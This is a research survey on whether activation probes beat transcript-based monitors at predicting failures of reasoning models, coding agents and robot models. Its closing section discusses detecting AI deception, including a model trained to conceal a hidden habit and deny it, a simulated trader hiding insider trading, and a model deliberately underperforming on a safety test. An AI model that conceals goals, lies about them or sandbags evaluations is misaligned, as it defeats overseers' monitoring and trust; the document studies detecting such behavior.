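In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more careful tests of what activations add. They collected 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their probe, a small transformer with at least 15 million parameters, took activations from two middle layers at each step of the reasoning and predicted whether the final answer would be correct.

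The text baseline had eleven features, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked, the number and length of its sentences, and where the answer appeared. Before evaluating the probes, Subhnil and colleagues decided that a probe would count as using information in the activations only if it beat the strongest baseline by at least 0.05 AUROC and the interval for the difference excluded zero.

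| Predictor | AUROC, 4B model | AUROC, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Text features, gradient boosting | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Text features plus the probe's score | 0.815 | 0.813 |

The probe's AUROC was higher than the better text baseline's by 0.035 for the smaller model and 0.036 for the larger one. Both intervals lay entirely between 0.03 and 0.05, so the advantage is real but smaller than the margin. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by 0.037 and 0.041, while adding the text features to the probe raised it by only 0.002 and 0.004. The probe seems to capture nearly all the predictive information in the text features, plus a little more.

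Some of the information the probe recovered was very simple. Its AUROC dropped to 0.73 and 0.72 after Subhnil and colleagues removed the part of its score that five variables could predict, including the length of the attempt and the difficulty of the problem. A technical fault may have limited the probe, because in about half of the attempts the activation for the final step actually came from an earlier step. The probe trained on roughly 100,000 attempts per model, so a shortage of data probably wasn't the limit.

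#### Finding the step that ruined a solution

Subhnil and colleagues also tried to find where solutions went wrong by having the model continue partial solutions from the failed attempts, usually 8 or 16 times each. If hardly any continuation succeeded from any point, even the start, the problem was out of reach. If the model could still succeed from the last point tested, the attempt was a near miss. Each remaining attempt had a fatal step, where success went from possible to very unlikely.

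The correctness probe was much better at catching near misses than other failures. For the larger model, it rated the wrong answer as probably right in 47% of near misses, 80% of attempts at out-of-reach problems and 82% of attempts with a fatal step. A second probe, trained on the same activations but using how often the continuations succeeded, ranked near misses and fatal-step failures in the opposite order. The order therefore depends on the probe's training as well as on the activations.

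The behavioral baseline used only the length of an attempt to locate the fatal step, picking the step a fixed fraction of the way through. Fatal steps usually come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. On 2,289 attempts by the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the fatal one 46.9% of the time. A probe trained for this purpose averaged 46.3% and didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the larger model, the only type of probe tested scored 40% to 43%, compared with 50% for the rule.

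The probe and the length rule made quite different mistakes. In about a third of the attempts, exactly one of them found the fatal step, which suggests that the probe had not merely learned the rule. An average of five versions of the probe beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one training scheme, but under another the difference could have been chance. The labels are noisy because they rest on few continuations per step, and nobody knows how high a perfect method would score. Combining length and activations might work better than using either alone.

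#### Separating kinds of failure

Internal signals did best at judging, from one failed attempt, whether a problem was out of reach or had a fatal step. Subhnil and colleagues used a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates part of a model's layer using a very large number of features, most of them zero at any time. For the larger model, a classifier on these features scored 0.721, against 0.666 for the best of twelve baselines. This lead of 0.055 met the margin, while the smaller model's lead of 0.049 fell just short. Removing problems with suspect labels widened the leads to 0.083 for the larger model and 0.065 for the smaller.

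The same classifier on ordinary activations scored only 0.646 and 0.580, worse than the best baseline. A transcoder computes its features from activations, so it can't add information about the failure. It seems to have made information already in the activations usable. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that part of the improvement comes from having 40 to 64 times as many features as the activations, but they didn't test a random expansion of the same size.

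### Length as a rival to hallucination detectors

Hallucinations are fluent statements by a model that are false or that its sources don't support. Many detectors use activations to find them, but several of these measure something close to response length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared elaborate detectors with simple length measures on three question-answering datasets, using two older open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. A third model judged which answers were correct. The table gives average AUROCs.

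| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, from output probabilities | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy, from disagreement among sampled answers | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore, from activations of sampled answers | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| eRank, from activations | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in the length of sampled answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

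For each model, at least one length measure did as well as or better than both activation-based detectors, but the measure differed by model. Variation in length was the best length measure for Llama but the worst for Mistral, so someone choosing in advance might have chosen badly. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, which suggests that it mostly captures the same information as length.

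Older evaluations hid this problem because their labels depended partly on answer length. Many scored answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and marked those below a threshold as wrong. In tests with Mistral, answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the threshold, even when they were correct. A detector that tracked length therefore seemed to detect errors. In one setting, EigenScore's average AUROC for Mistral was 0.82 with the ROUGE labels and 0.66 with the judge's labels.

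But EigenScore and eRank aren't trained on labeled hallucinations, so this result is weak evidence about trained probes. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors, some trained on labels and some not, on six datasets. In four datasets, the prompt contained both the correct and the false answer, and a word-similarity score with no access to any model reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.98. On HaluBench, that score was at chance and the detectors that used no labels were near chance, but two trained probes reached about 0.91. On RAGTruth, all the detectors were near chance, scoring between 0.43 and 0.57.

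The HaluBench result shows that trained probes can detect something the crude word-similarity score misses. It doesn't show how much probes would add to a good text monitor, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed the score to expose flaws in datasets and didn't train it on labels.

Another 2026 paper, *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, compared a detector based on internal states with an outside judge in four length groups, which held length roughly constant. The internal detector led by 0.01 to 0.07 AUROC in every group and reached 0.98 in one. Length can't explain that lead, but a text classifier trained on the same labels would have been a stronger baseline than the judge.

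*Grounding Probes* (2026) comes closer to separating the value of computation from the value of access. Its probes read the activations of a second model, the observer, as it processes the original model's text. They scored 0.894, compared with 0.664 for answer length, and 0.881 among answers of similar length. The method uses only the original model's text, so it is a behavioral monitor even though it contains a probe. It illustrates how computation can make the information in a transcript usable. *Grounding Probes* didn't test probes on the original model's own activations in the same way, so the extra value of access to that model remains unknown.

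Length is also a stronger baseline on some tasks than on others. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence and two facts about the case raised this only to 0.858. But on narrow questions with short answers, length scored 0.449, slightly worse than chance, so a probe that easily beats length on those questions has beaten only a weak baseline.

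### Rules for a fair comparison

The most important choice in these tests is the behavioral baseline. If Subhnil and colleagues had used logistic regression as their only text baseline, their probe would have led by 0.059 and 0.071, clearing the margin for both models. With gradient boosting on the same eleven features as the baseline, the probe did not clear the margin for either model. A fair test should therefore try several behavioral monitors, including a trained text classifier and a language model that reads the transcript, and compare the probe with the strongest. If a deployed monitor could question the model, the comparison should include follow-up questions too.

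Probes and text monitors also need the same labels, the same training and test split, and similar tuning effort. Probes offer many choices, such as the layer and the token position, and picking the best one on the test data inflates the score. Suppose probes on 40 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.80, measured with independent random errors of about 0.02. The best of them would then score about 0.84 on average. Errors at neighboring layers are similar, so the real inflation would be smaller, but a text monitor tested with only one setting would have none.

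Splitting the data carelessly can also change a conclusion. For the smaller model, Subhnil and colleagues found that the probe missed fatal-step failures 3.7 percentage points more often than near misses, after adjusting for other differences. When they let attempts at the same problem appear in both the training and the test data, the gap grew to 8.5 points, above the 8-point minimum they had set for a meaningful effect.

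Researchers should set such minimums before they see the results, because otherwise they could count a lead of 0.036 as either a success or a failure. The minimum should depend on how large an improvement would make internal access worthwhile. The 0.05 margin is a convention, and a company that checks millions of runs might reasonably accept less.

The confidence interval should be for the difference between the monitors' scores, not for each score separately, because two monitors tested on the same runs tend to do well or badly together. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 and the errors correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the difference is only 0.009. A lead of 0.03 is then clear evidence, even though the separate 95% intervals would overlap. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the probe adds nothing. To show that any gain is too small to matter, the whole interval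 must lie below the margin. This test should cover both the probe's own lead over the behavioral monitor and the incremental gain from adding the probe to it. Even a clear gain may partly reflect which tasks are hard, unless the test also compares runs of the same task.

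## Task difficulty as the shared source of high scores

Some tasks are much harder than others, so a monitor can rank runs well just by tracking which tasks are hard. Most published scores could reflect this, because they pool runs of many tasks. Comparing two runs of the same task rules this out, because the difficulty is the same for both.

### Two Django tasks

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example with two tasks based on bug reports from Django, a framework for building websites. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easier one nine times and the harder one once. Suppose a monitor scores every run with its task's failure rate, so each run of the easier task scores 0.1 and each run of the harder task scores 0.9.

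The 20 runs include ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs.

| Pair | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the hard task, success on the easy task | 81 | 81 |
| Failure on the easy task, success on the hard task | 1 | 0 |
| Both runs on the same task | 18 | 9 (ties count half) |

The monitor gets 90 of the 100 pairs right, for a pooled AUROC of 0.90, without using anything from the runs it scores. Within either task, all the scores are equal, so the AUROC is 0.50.

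The same split works for any monitor. AUROC is an average over pairs, so with $w$ as the share of pairs in which both runs belong to the same task,

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

In the Django example, $w$ is 0.18, $A_{\text{within}}$ is 0.5 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 81/82, or about 0.99.

The share $w$ shrinks quickly as a benchmark grows. If task $u$ has $P_u$ failed runs and $N_u$ successful ones,

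$$w = \frac{\sum_u P_u N_u}{\left(\sum_u P_u\right)\left(\sum_u N_u\right)}.$$

If all $T$ tasks have the same number of runs and the same failure rate, this fraction equals $1/T$. Differences in difficulty make it smaller, because a task that the agent always solves or always fails contributes no same-task pairs. On a benchmark of 500 equally sampled tasks, at most 0.2% of the pairs compare runs of the same task.

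A monitor that identified every failing run would rank both kinds of pair perfectly, so being able to identify individual failures does raise the pooled score. But a monitor can also get a high pooled score without this ability. If $w$ is 0.001, a monitor with a cross-task AUROC of 0.95 and a within-task AUROC of 0.50 scores 0.95 overall. Another monitor with 0.75 across tasks and 0.80 within them scores only 0.75, although only this one can distinguish failing from successful runs of the same task. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of such reversals and relates them to Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups reverses a pattern found in each of them.

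If an agent tries each task only once, $w$ is zero. CURA's near-tie between eight signals and a plain token count came from single attempts, so it can't show whether either monitor would pick out the failing run of a given task.

### What repeated attempts show

To measure within-task AUROC, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used four public collections in which the same model had attempted the same task several times.

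| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Runs that failed | Model-task pairs with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | three Llama 3 models | 83% | 22% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 52% | 28% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models | 58% | 22% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 10,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | not given | 41%, 35% |

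The within-task comparisons hold both the task and the model fixed. In the collections with a reported figure, at least 99.93% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUROC differ in task, model or both.

The main control is a difficulty oracle, which scores each run by how often the same model failed its other attempts at the task. The oracle had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 on SWE-agent and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. The within-task version gives every attempt its task's overall failure rate, so attempts at the same task tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

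The oracle needs a record of other attempts, so nobody could use it on a new task. A simple predictor that used only the words of the bug report and the name of the software project reached just 0.60 on SWE-agent and 0.62 on SWE-rebench. Richer descriptions of the task do better. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of coding tasks from the problem statement, the project's code, the tests and a reference solution. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that this method had an AUROC of 0.841 on new SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 0.786 with the problem statement alone.

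Those two figures partly reflect knowledge of the agents. Ge and colleagues combined each task's estimated difficulty with each agent's known ability, and strong agents succeed more often whatever the task. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) measured this effect on 17 agent benchmarks. A predictor that gave every task the same difficulty still scored 0.715 using only the agents' abilities.

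The agents mattered less on LiveClawBench, where model identity alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.568, while the benchmark designers' difficulty tier and subject label gave 0.826. Monitors that used the run itself scored 0.73 to 0.75 pooled and 0.50 to 0.54 within tasks. The two labels had a higher pooled score than the monitors, even though the labels are the same for every attempt at a task.

#### When the run itself becomes informative

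On SWE-agent, behavioral monitors improved as the run went on. They used features such as message lengths, error words and repetition.

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| None (difficulty oracle) | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC also rose, from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, so the upward trend does not come only from short runs dropping out of the later rows.

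Nothing similar happened on SWE-rebench, where within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth while the pooled figure was about 0.67. Model strength may explain the difference. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, stronger models had less predictable failures, with a rank correlation of −0.66. Within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. On SWE-agent, it was 0.64 after ten turns for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.57 for the 405-billion-parameter one. These models differ in more than strength, so the correlation doesn't establish a cause. If it continues to hold, though, tests on small open models will overstate how well monitors work on the models companies deploy.

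A weak choice of features could also produce low scores, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested other researchers' monitors. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, reduce a run to a sequence of actions such as search, edit and execute, and measure how the agent moves among them. They reported an AUROC of 0.799 on SWE-agent, well above the 0.659 for length alone. On a set of telecom support tasks, they reported 0.941. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the method and got 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs. After one turn, the rebuilt monitor scored 0.565 with all tasks pooled and 0.507 within tasks.

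They also found that a common way of testing early warnings gives the monitor a hint about each run's final length. Cho and colleagues report that the first half of a run gives 92% of the full run's AUROC on SWE-agent, but the halfway point is unknown until the run has ended. The rebuilt monitor scored 0.63 when given the first quarter of each run and 0.57 when given a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. Final length alone scored 0.61.

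### Length against activations on the same runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared length with activations by replaying runs of Laguna-XS.2 on 500 coding tasks and cutting them after one, three, five and ten turns. They trained linear probes on activations from four of the model's 40 layers. The length monitor used the number of tokens so far, its logarithm and the number of turns.

The length monitor led the best probe in pooled AUROC by 0.071, 0.093, 0.055 and 0.029 at the four points. Within tasks, the monitor scored 0.502 to 0.503 and the probes averaged 0.513. No probe differed significantly from chance. On the second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the probes averaged 0.509, and one result, 0.551, differed significantly from chance.

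The comparison between the two monitors therefore measured which ranked tasks better, and neither could pick out the failing attempts. The probes had plenty of information about the task. From the activations, a probe could recover the length of the run almost exactly and identify the software project with an AUROC of up to 1.00. A planted feature that encoded the outcome also gave a perfect score, so the method could find a run-level signal when one existed.

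A small run-level signal could still have gone unnoticed. For a task with $P$ failures and $N$ successes, a monitor with no skill has a within-task AUROC that varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{P+N+1}{12PN}}.$$

For a task with five failures and five successes, the uncertainty is 0.19, so averaging over 100 such tasks still leaves an uncertainty of about 0.02. The comparison on Laguna-XS.2 had 142 tasks with both outcomes. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that it could reliably detect a within-task AUROC of 0.554 but not one of 0.53.

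The comparison also left out every run longer than 16,000 tokens, because replaying those would have taken too much memory. Its probes were linear and used only the last token of a turn. It therefore provides little evidence about long runs, where behavioral signals were strongest, or about more elaborate probes.

### The same pattern in mathematics

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, applied the same split to an earlier result from Joey David. David had reported that a probe could use the first four tokens of a model's solution to a mathematics problem to predict whether the model would solve it, with an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut rebuilt the probe using a public collection of 256 solutions to each of 128 problems, all generated by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

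The rebuilt probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Bulut then tested it within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers to compare, and its AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). It was also indistinguishable from chance at nine later points, up to 512 tokens into the solution.

Four tokens reveal almost nothing about how a solution will go, so the probe was presumably using information about the problem, which the model had just processed. Consistent with this, the pooled score fell to 0.59 after 16 tokens and about 0.56 after 32, as information about the problem faded from the latest activations. The difficulty oracle, which used each problem's 255 other solutions, scored 0.981 on the same runs.

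Bulut then looked for a run-level signal that the pooled training might have hidden. After subtracting each problem's average activation, a new probe was still at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. Separate probes for each problem worked well on only three of the 22 problems, and those three accounted for just 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of the three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. A length monitor would also catch these failures, though only at the end of the run.

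#### A test fixed in advance

Bulut also ran a preregistered test in which two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, attempted problems from the MATH benchmark. The baseline used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, simple counts from its text and which model attempted it. Bulut then added fifteen signals from the first 512 tokens, including how uncertain the model's next-token predictions were and how much its activations changed from token to token.

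On held-out problems, the extra signals raised AUROC from 0.828 to 0.853. This gain of 0.026 had a wide 95% interval, from −0.054 to +0.167, because the test set had only 33 runs. Bulut had required the whole interval to lie above zero, so the signals failed the test. But the interval also includes gains three times as large as the 0.05 margin in Subhnil and colleagues' study, so the result hardly counts as evidence that early signals are useless. The baseline already ranked all 16 Gemma runs perfectly, so the signals could improve the ranking only for Ministral's 17 runs. The within-problem result, with thousands of solutions, is much stronger evidence.

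He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, found a similar drop across four models. Probes on activations from early in a solution had average AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.72 across questions on three benchmarks, but only 0.51 to 0.55 within questions. For one model on grade-school mathematics, however, the score barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62. Probes trained on pairs of solutions to the same question did better, mostly near the end of a solution.

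#### Output probabilities

Behavioral signals have the same weakness. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the certainty of responses from five reasoning models as how strongly the model favored its top token over the twentieth most likely one, averaged over the response. The correct response had higher certainty than the incorrect one in 80.1% of pairs that answered different questions and 58.3% of pairs that answered the same question. About 99% of all pairs answered different questions, so the pooled AUROC of 0.799 was close to the first figure.

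Part of this gap comes from questions that a model always or never gets right. Zhou and colleagues measured how well average certainty ranked questions by success rate. The score fell from 0.740 to 0.666 when they kept only questions with both correct and incorrect answers. The difference between this score and the within-question AUROC of 0.615 was no longer statistically clear. Certainty still carries some information about the individual answer, which was concentrated near the end of the response. The information about difficulty was available within about the first thousand tokens.

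### Activations as a measure of difficulty

A difficulty signal is still useful, and activations can be a good source of one. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They compared the probes with question length and TF-IDF, which represents a text by its distinctive words. The table gives some of the resulting AUROCs. In the GPT-OSS rows, the prediction is whether the most common of five answers is right, and in the code rows, it is whether any of five programs works.

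| Model and task | Probe | Distinctive words | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, low reasoning | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, high reasoning | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, code | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, code | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

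The probe did better in most settings, often by a lot, with exceptions such as the second and last rows. Its within-task AUROC must be 0.5 because every attempt at a question begins with the same prompt and so gets the same score. The same is true of the earlier probe that predicted code correctness before generation.

These probes measure something more specific than how hard people find a question. On contest problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results, the probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human ratings did at every level of reasoning. Its predictions got worse as the model reasoned for longer, and the correlation between predicted and actual success rates fell from 0.58 with low reasoning to 0.40 with high reasoning.

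Much of this signal may be available without access to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a model's own activations with probes on a different model that had read the same question. The outside probes did as well for every model on mathematics and for two of three models on factual questions. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so a second model's difficulty signal is a good substitute. On questions where the models' results differed, probes on a model's own activations had a modest advantage for factual questions and none for mathematics.

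Some evidence suggests that probes capture more than task difficulty. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a probe beat a language-model judge at all five difficulty levels of the MATH benchmark, for all three models tested, by 0.021 to 0.188. Its advantage therefore didn't come only from separating easy levels from hard ones. But problems within a level still differ in difficulty, and the comparison had no confidence intervals for individual levels. Subhnil and colleagues' probe also kept an AUROC above 0.7 after they removed what difficulty and length could predict, though it scored finished attempts.

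### Choosing tasks and stopping runs

When a probe and a behavioral monitor tie on pooled AUROC, the most likely explanation is often that both detect hard tasks rather than failing runs. Either one may be good enough for deciding where to allocate computing power, since that decision depends on differences between tasks.

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each question to one of five model settings, weighing the predicted chance of success against the price. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive setting at about 70% lower cost. Zhou and colleagues similarly used output probabilities to decide how many answers to draw for each question, stopping before the maximum of 256 when the early tokens showed high certainty. They also gave more weight to answers with high certainty near the end. Compared with always taking a majority vote among 256 answers, their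 method used 82% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%.

Estimating difficulty is harder before any model has attempted the task. In Krsteski and Meyer's study, the best predictor had a rank correlation with measured difficulty of 0.40 on familiar benchmarks and 0.23 on new ones. Still, the correlation for task description length was only about 0.1, and the full method used roughly 25 times fewer tokens than running agents ten times on every task.

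Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared both uses of a monitor by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 53 tasks when it took them in turn. It solved 162 when a policy chose tasks by their estimated chance of success per token, with estimates that started from the other model's record on the same tasks. Knowing the exact success rates would have raised this to 173. However, the policies used each task's average token use, which a developer wouldn't normally know in advance.

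Stopping runs early didn't help. On 250 tasks with Laguna-XS.2, a policy that abandoned suspicious runs after five turns solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than a policy that chose tasks by difficulty. It also solved no more tasks than a policy that took them in turn. Adding early stops to the difficulty-based policy made no clear difference.

Suppose a fifth of a run's cost is already spent, and the alternative is to start an equally promising task from scratch. Stopping the run after an alarm is worthwhile only if the alarm lowers its estimated chance of success by more than a fifth. For a run with a 50% chance, the estimate must fall below 40%, which requires alarms to be more than 1.5 times as common in failing runs as in successful ones. If the policy has already picked a task with a 90% chance, the estimate must fall below 72%, and alarms must be more than 3.5 times as common in failing runs.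 With normally distributed scores, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.55 that flags 10% of successful runs catches about 13% of failing ones, a ratio of only 1.3. At an AUROC of 0.84, it would catch about 55%, a ratio of about 5.5.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated monitors of different quality to find how accurate one must be for early stopping to help. On Laguna-XS.2, early stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. If the monitor made more of its mistakes on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. The real early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55.

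These thresholds apply to stopping after five turns, and later alarms may be more useful. FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues discuss, cut token use by 15% to 20% on coding tasks by restarting runs that looked likely to fail. It raised no alarms in the first 20 steps, and it was trained partly on pairs of failed and successful runs of the same task. A monitor that calls for help may also not need to be as accurate as one that stops a run, because the agent keeps the work it has done. However, in a study by Vasudev and colleagues, a critic that predicted failure well on recorded runs sometimes lowered the success rate when it intervened, because it disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

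## Failures that the visible record does not show

Internal access should help most when the transcript contains little evidence of a failure. The failure may not have appeared yet because the model is still working toward an answer, or the model may write something that conceals it. Concealment is the closest AI counterpart to Meehl's broken leg. A monitor that only reads the transcript should do badly in both cases. But a behavioral monitor can also use facts about the task or ask the model questions, so it isn't obvious that a probe will predict failures better.

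### Before the model states an answer

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested early prediction on Ouro-RLTT, a small looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. The model runs its 48 layers four times per token instead of once, so a probe can read the same layer at four stages of the computation.

A probe's output counts as a forecast only if the solution hasn't yet stated its answer, which was hard to guarantee. Kirin first cut each solution at the line "FINAL ANSWER" and gave the probe everything before it. On a set of logic puzzles, 56% of the solutions had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. For a new test, Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of each solution and left out solutions that a text detector flagged as already containing an answer.

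The task in each puzzle was to decide, from a few facts and if-then rules, whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The test used 412 solutions, 45 of them wrong.

| Predictor, after 48 tokens | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability the model gave to its own tokens | 0.515 |
| Distinctive words in the prompt and the 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| Length of the prompt and of the required proof | 0.686 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
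| Fine-tuned text model (DeBERTa) | 0.770 |

The probe has a large lead over the model's token probabilities but not over the fine-tuned text model. (The text model's result was fragile, however. It fell to 0.523 when Kirin labeled each solution by the first final answer it gave instead of the last, while the probe scored 0.777.)

Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles to test how much of the probe's success came from detecting hard questions. The new baseline combined the token probabilities with six facts about the puzzle, including the correct option, which no deployed monitor would have access to. The baseline scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

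The probe also did well on the stricter within-task test, but no better than a simple word-frequency classifier given the same 48 tokens. The test used 73 pairs of solutions, each with one right and one wrong solution to the same puzzle. The probe gave the right solution the better score in 74% of pairs, compared with 75% for the classifier and 52% for the baseline. Most of the early monitors in the previous section did worse than the probe.

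Both seem to have detected haste. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong solution committed to its answer first 78% of the time. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. So the wording already revealed the failure before any answer appeared.

The within-puzzle result may not generalize. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on grade-school mathematics problems and 57% on a closely related model, and neither figure differed clearly from chance. Once the model had finished several solutions to the same question, the early probe also added nothing measurable to the prediction beyond how much those solutions agreed.

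### Before a robot passes the point of no return

An early alarm is useful only if someone can still prevent the failure. For most agents it is hard to tell when it becomes too late, but a robot simulator can restart several times from any saved checkpoint to estimate the robot's chance of success from there. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, used this method to compare the timing of alarms with a point of no return, which they defined as the first checkpoint from which the estimated chance of success stays at or below 10%.

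The experiment used OpenVLA-7B, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It succeeded in 51.6% of 500 attempts at ten household tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. The monitor was a logistic regression on activations averaged over the last 40 steps. In one version, a sparse autoencoder first converted the activations into 2,048 features, of which only 64 could be active at a time. Before the point of no return, this version had an AUROC of 0.71 and the version with raw activations had 0.65, but the intervals overlap heavily.

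| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts that set off an alarm | Failures flagged in time | Median warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

At the middle threshold and OpenVLA's overall failure rate, 100 attempts would produce about 27 alarms in time to help and 13 false ones. That could be useful if responding to an alarm takes little effort, for example if a person only has to glance at a screen.

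The alarms came early enough in many cases. The main comparison doesn't show whether they required internal access, because its only baseline always predicted the more common outcome at each step. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts at putting a book in a desk caddy and 12% of attempts at the moka pots, so a monitor that used only the task's identity might also have scored well.

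Some of the internal features also correspond to behavior visible on video. Of the 30 attempts that activated one feature most, 29 failed. In the videos, Rogers and colleagues saw the robot standing almost still near the object it was supposed to pick up. A motion sensor might have detected many of the same failures.

In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla also found that internal signals predict failure in a different robot model, π0.5. The strongest signal was how confidently a probe could read the direction of the robot's movement from the activations. But they summarized each signal over a whole episode, so their result doesn't show how early a warning could come.

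### Why a lie might leave an internal trace

The argument for internal access is stronger when a model conceals something. The research organization FAR.AI makes this argument in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). If a model has a secret goal and always denies it, its replies may contain no evidence of the goal. But the model probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding it in order to lie only when it can get away with it and keep its story consistent. Those representations would be in its activations. The argument is weaker for a model that has merely learned to answer "No" whenever someone asks if it is misaligned, since that reflex doesn't require a belief.

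For example, FAR.AI trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having any such goal. Despite the denial, an investigator could notice the habit by comparing a few dozen physics answers with answers on other subjects. Comparing many transcripts can expose a failure that isn't apparent in one, so the argument for internal access is strongest for behavior that is rare or that an investigator wouldn't think to look for.

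FAR.AI also accepts that probes may generalize worse than language models that read transcripts. These models start with broad knowledge of the world, which may help them detect kinds of deception they haven't seen before.

### Deception probes against a reader of the transcript

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) ran an influential early test on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained probes on two simple sets of examples, one contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive and the other consisting of replies in short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, including a simulated trader that hid its insider trading and a model that deliberately did badly on a safety test.

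Probes trained only on simple examples separated honest from deceptive replies with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test set. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies.

However, Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary of the same work, describes a baseline that performed comparably to the best probes without internal access, even though the researchers had spent more time improving the probes. In this baseline, GPT-4o read each transcript and judged whether Llama had been deceptive. The transcripts in these tests usually made the deception obvious, so we would expect similar performance. Apollo Research named the harder case, in which the deception isn't obvious from the transcript, as a question for later work.

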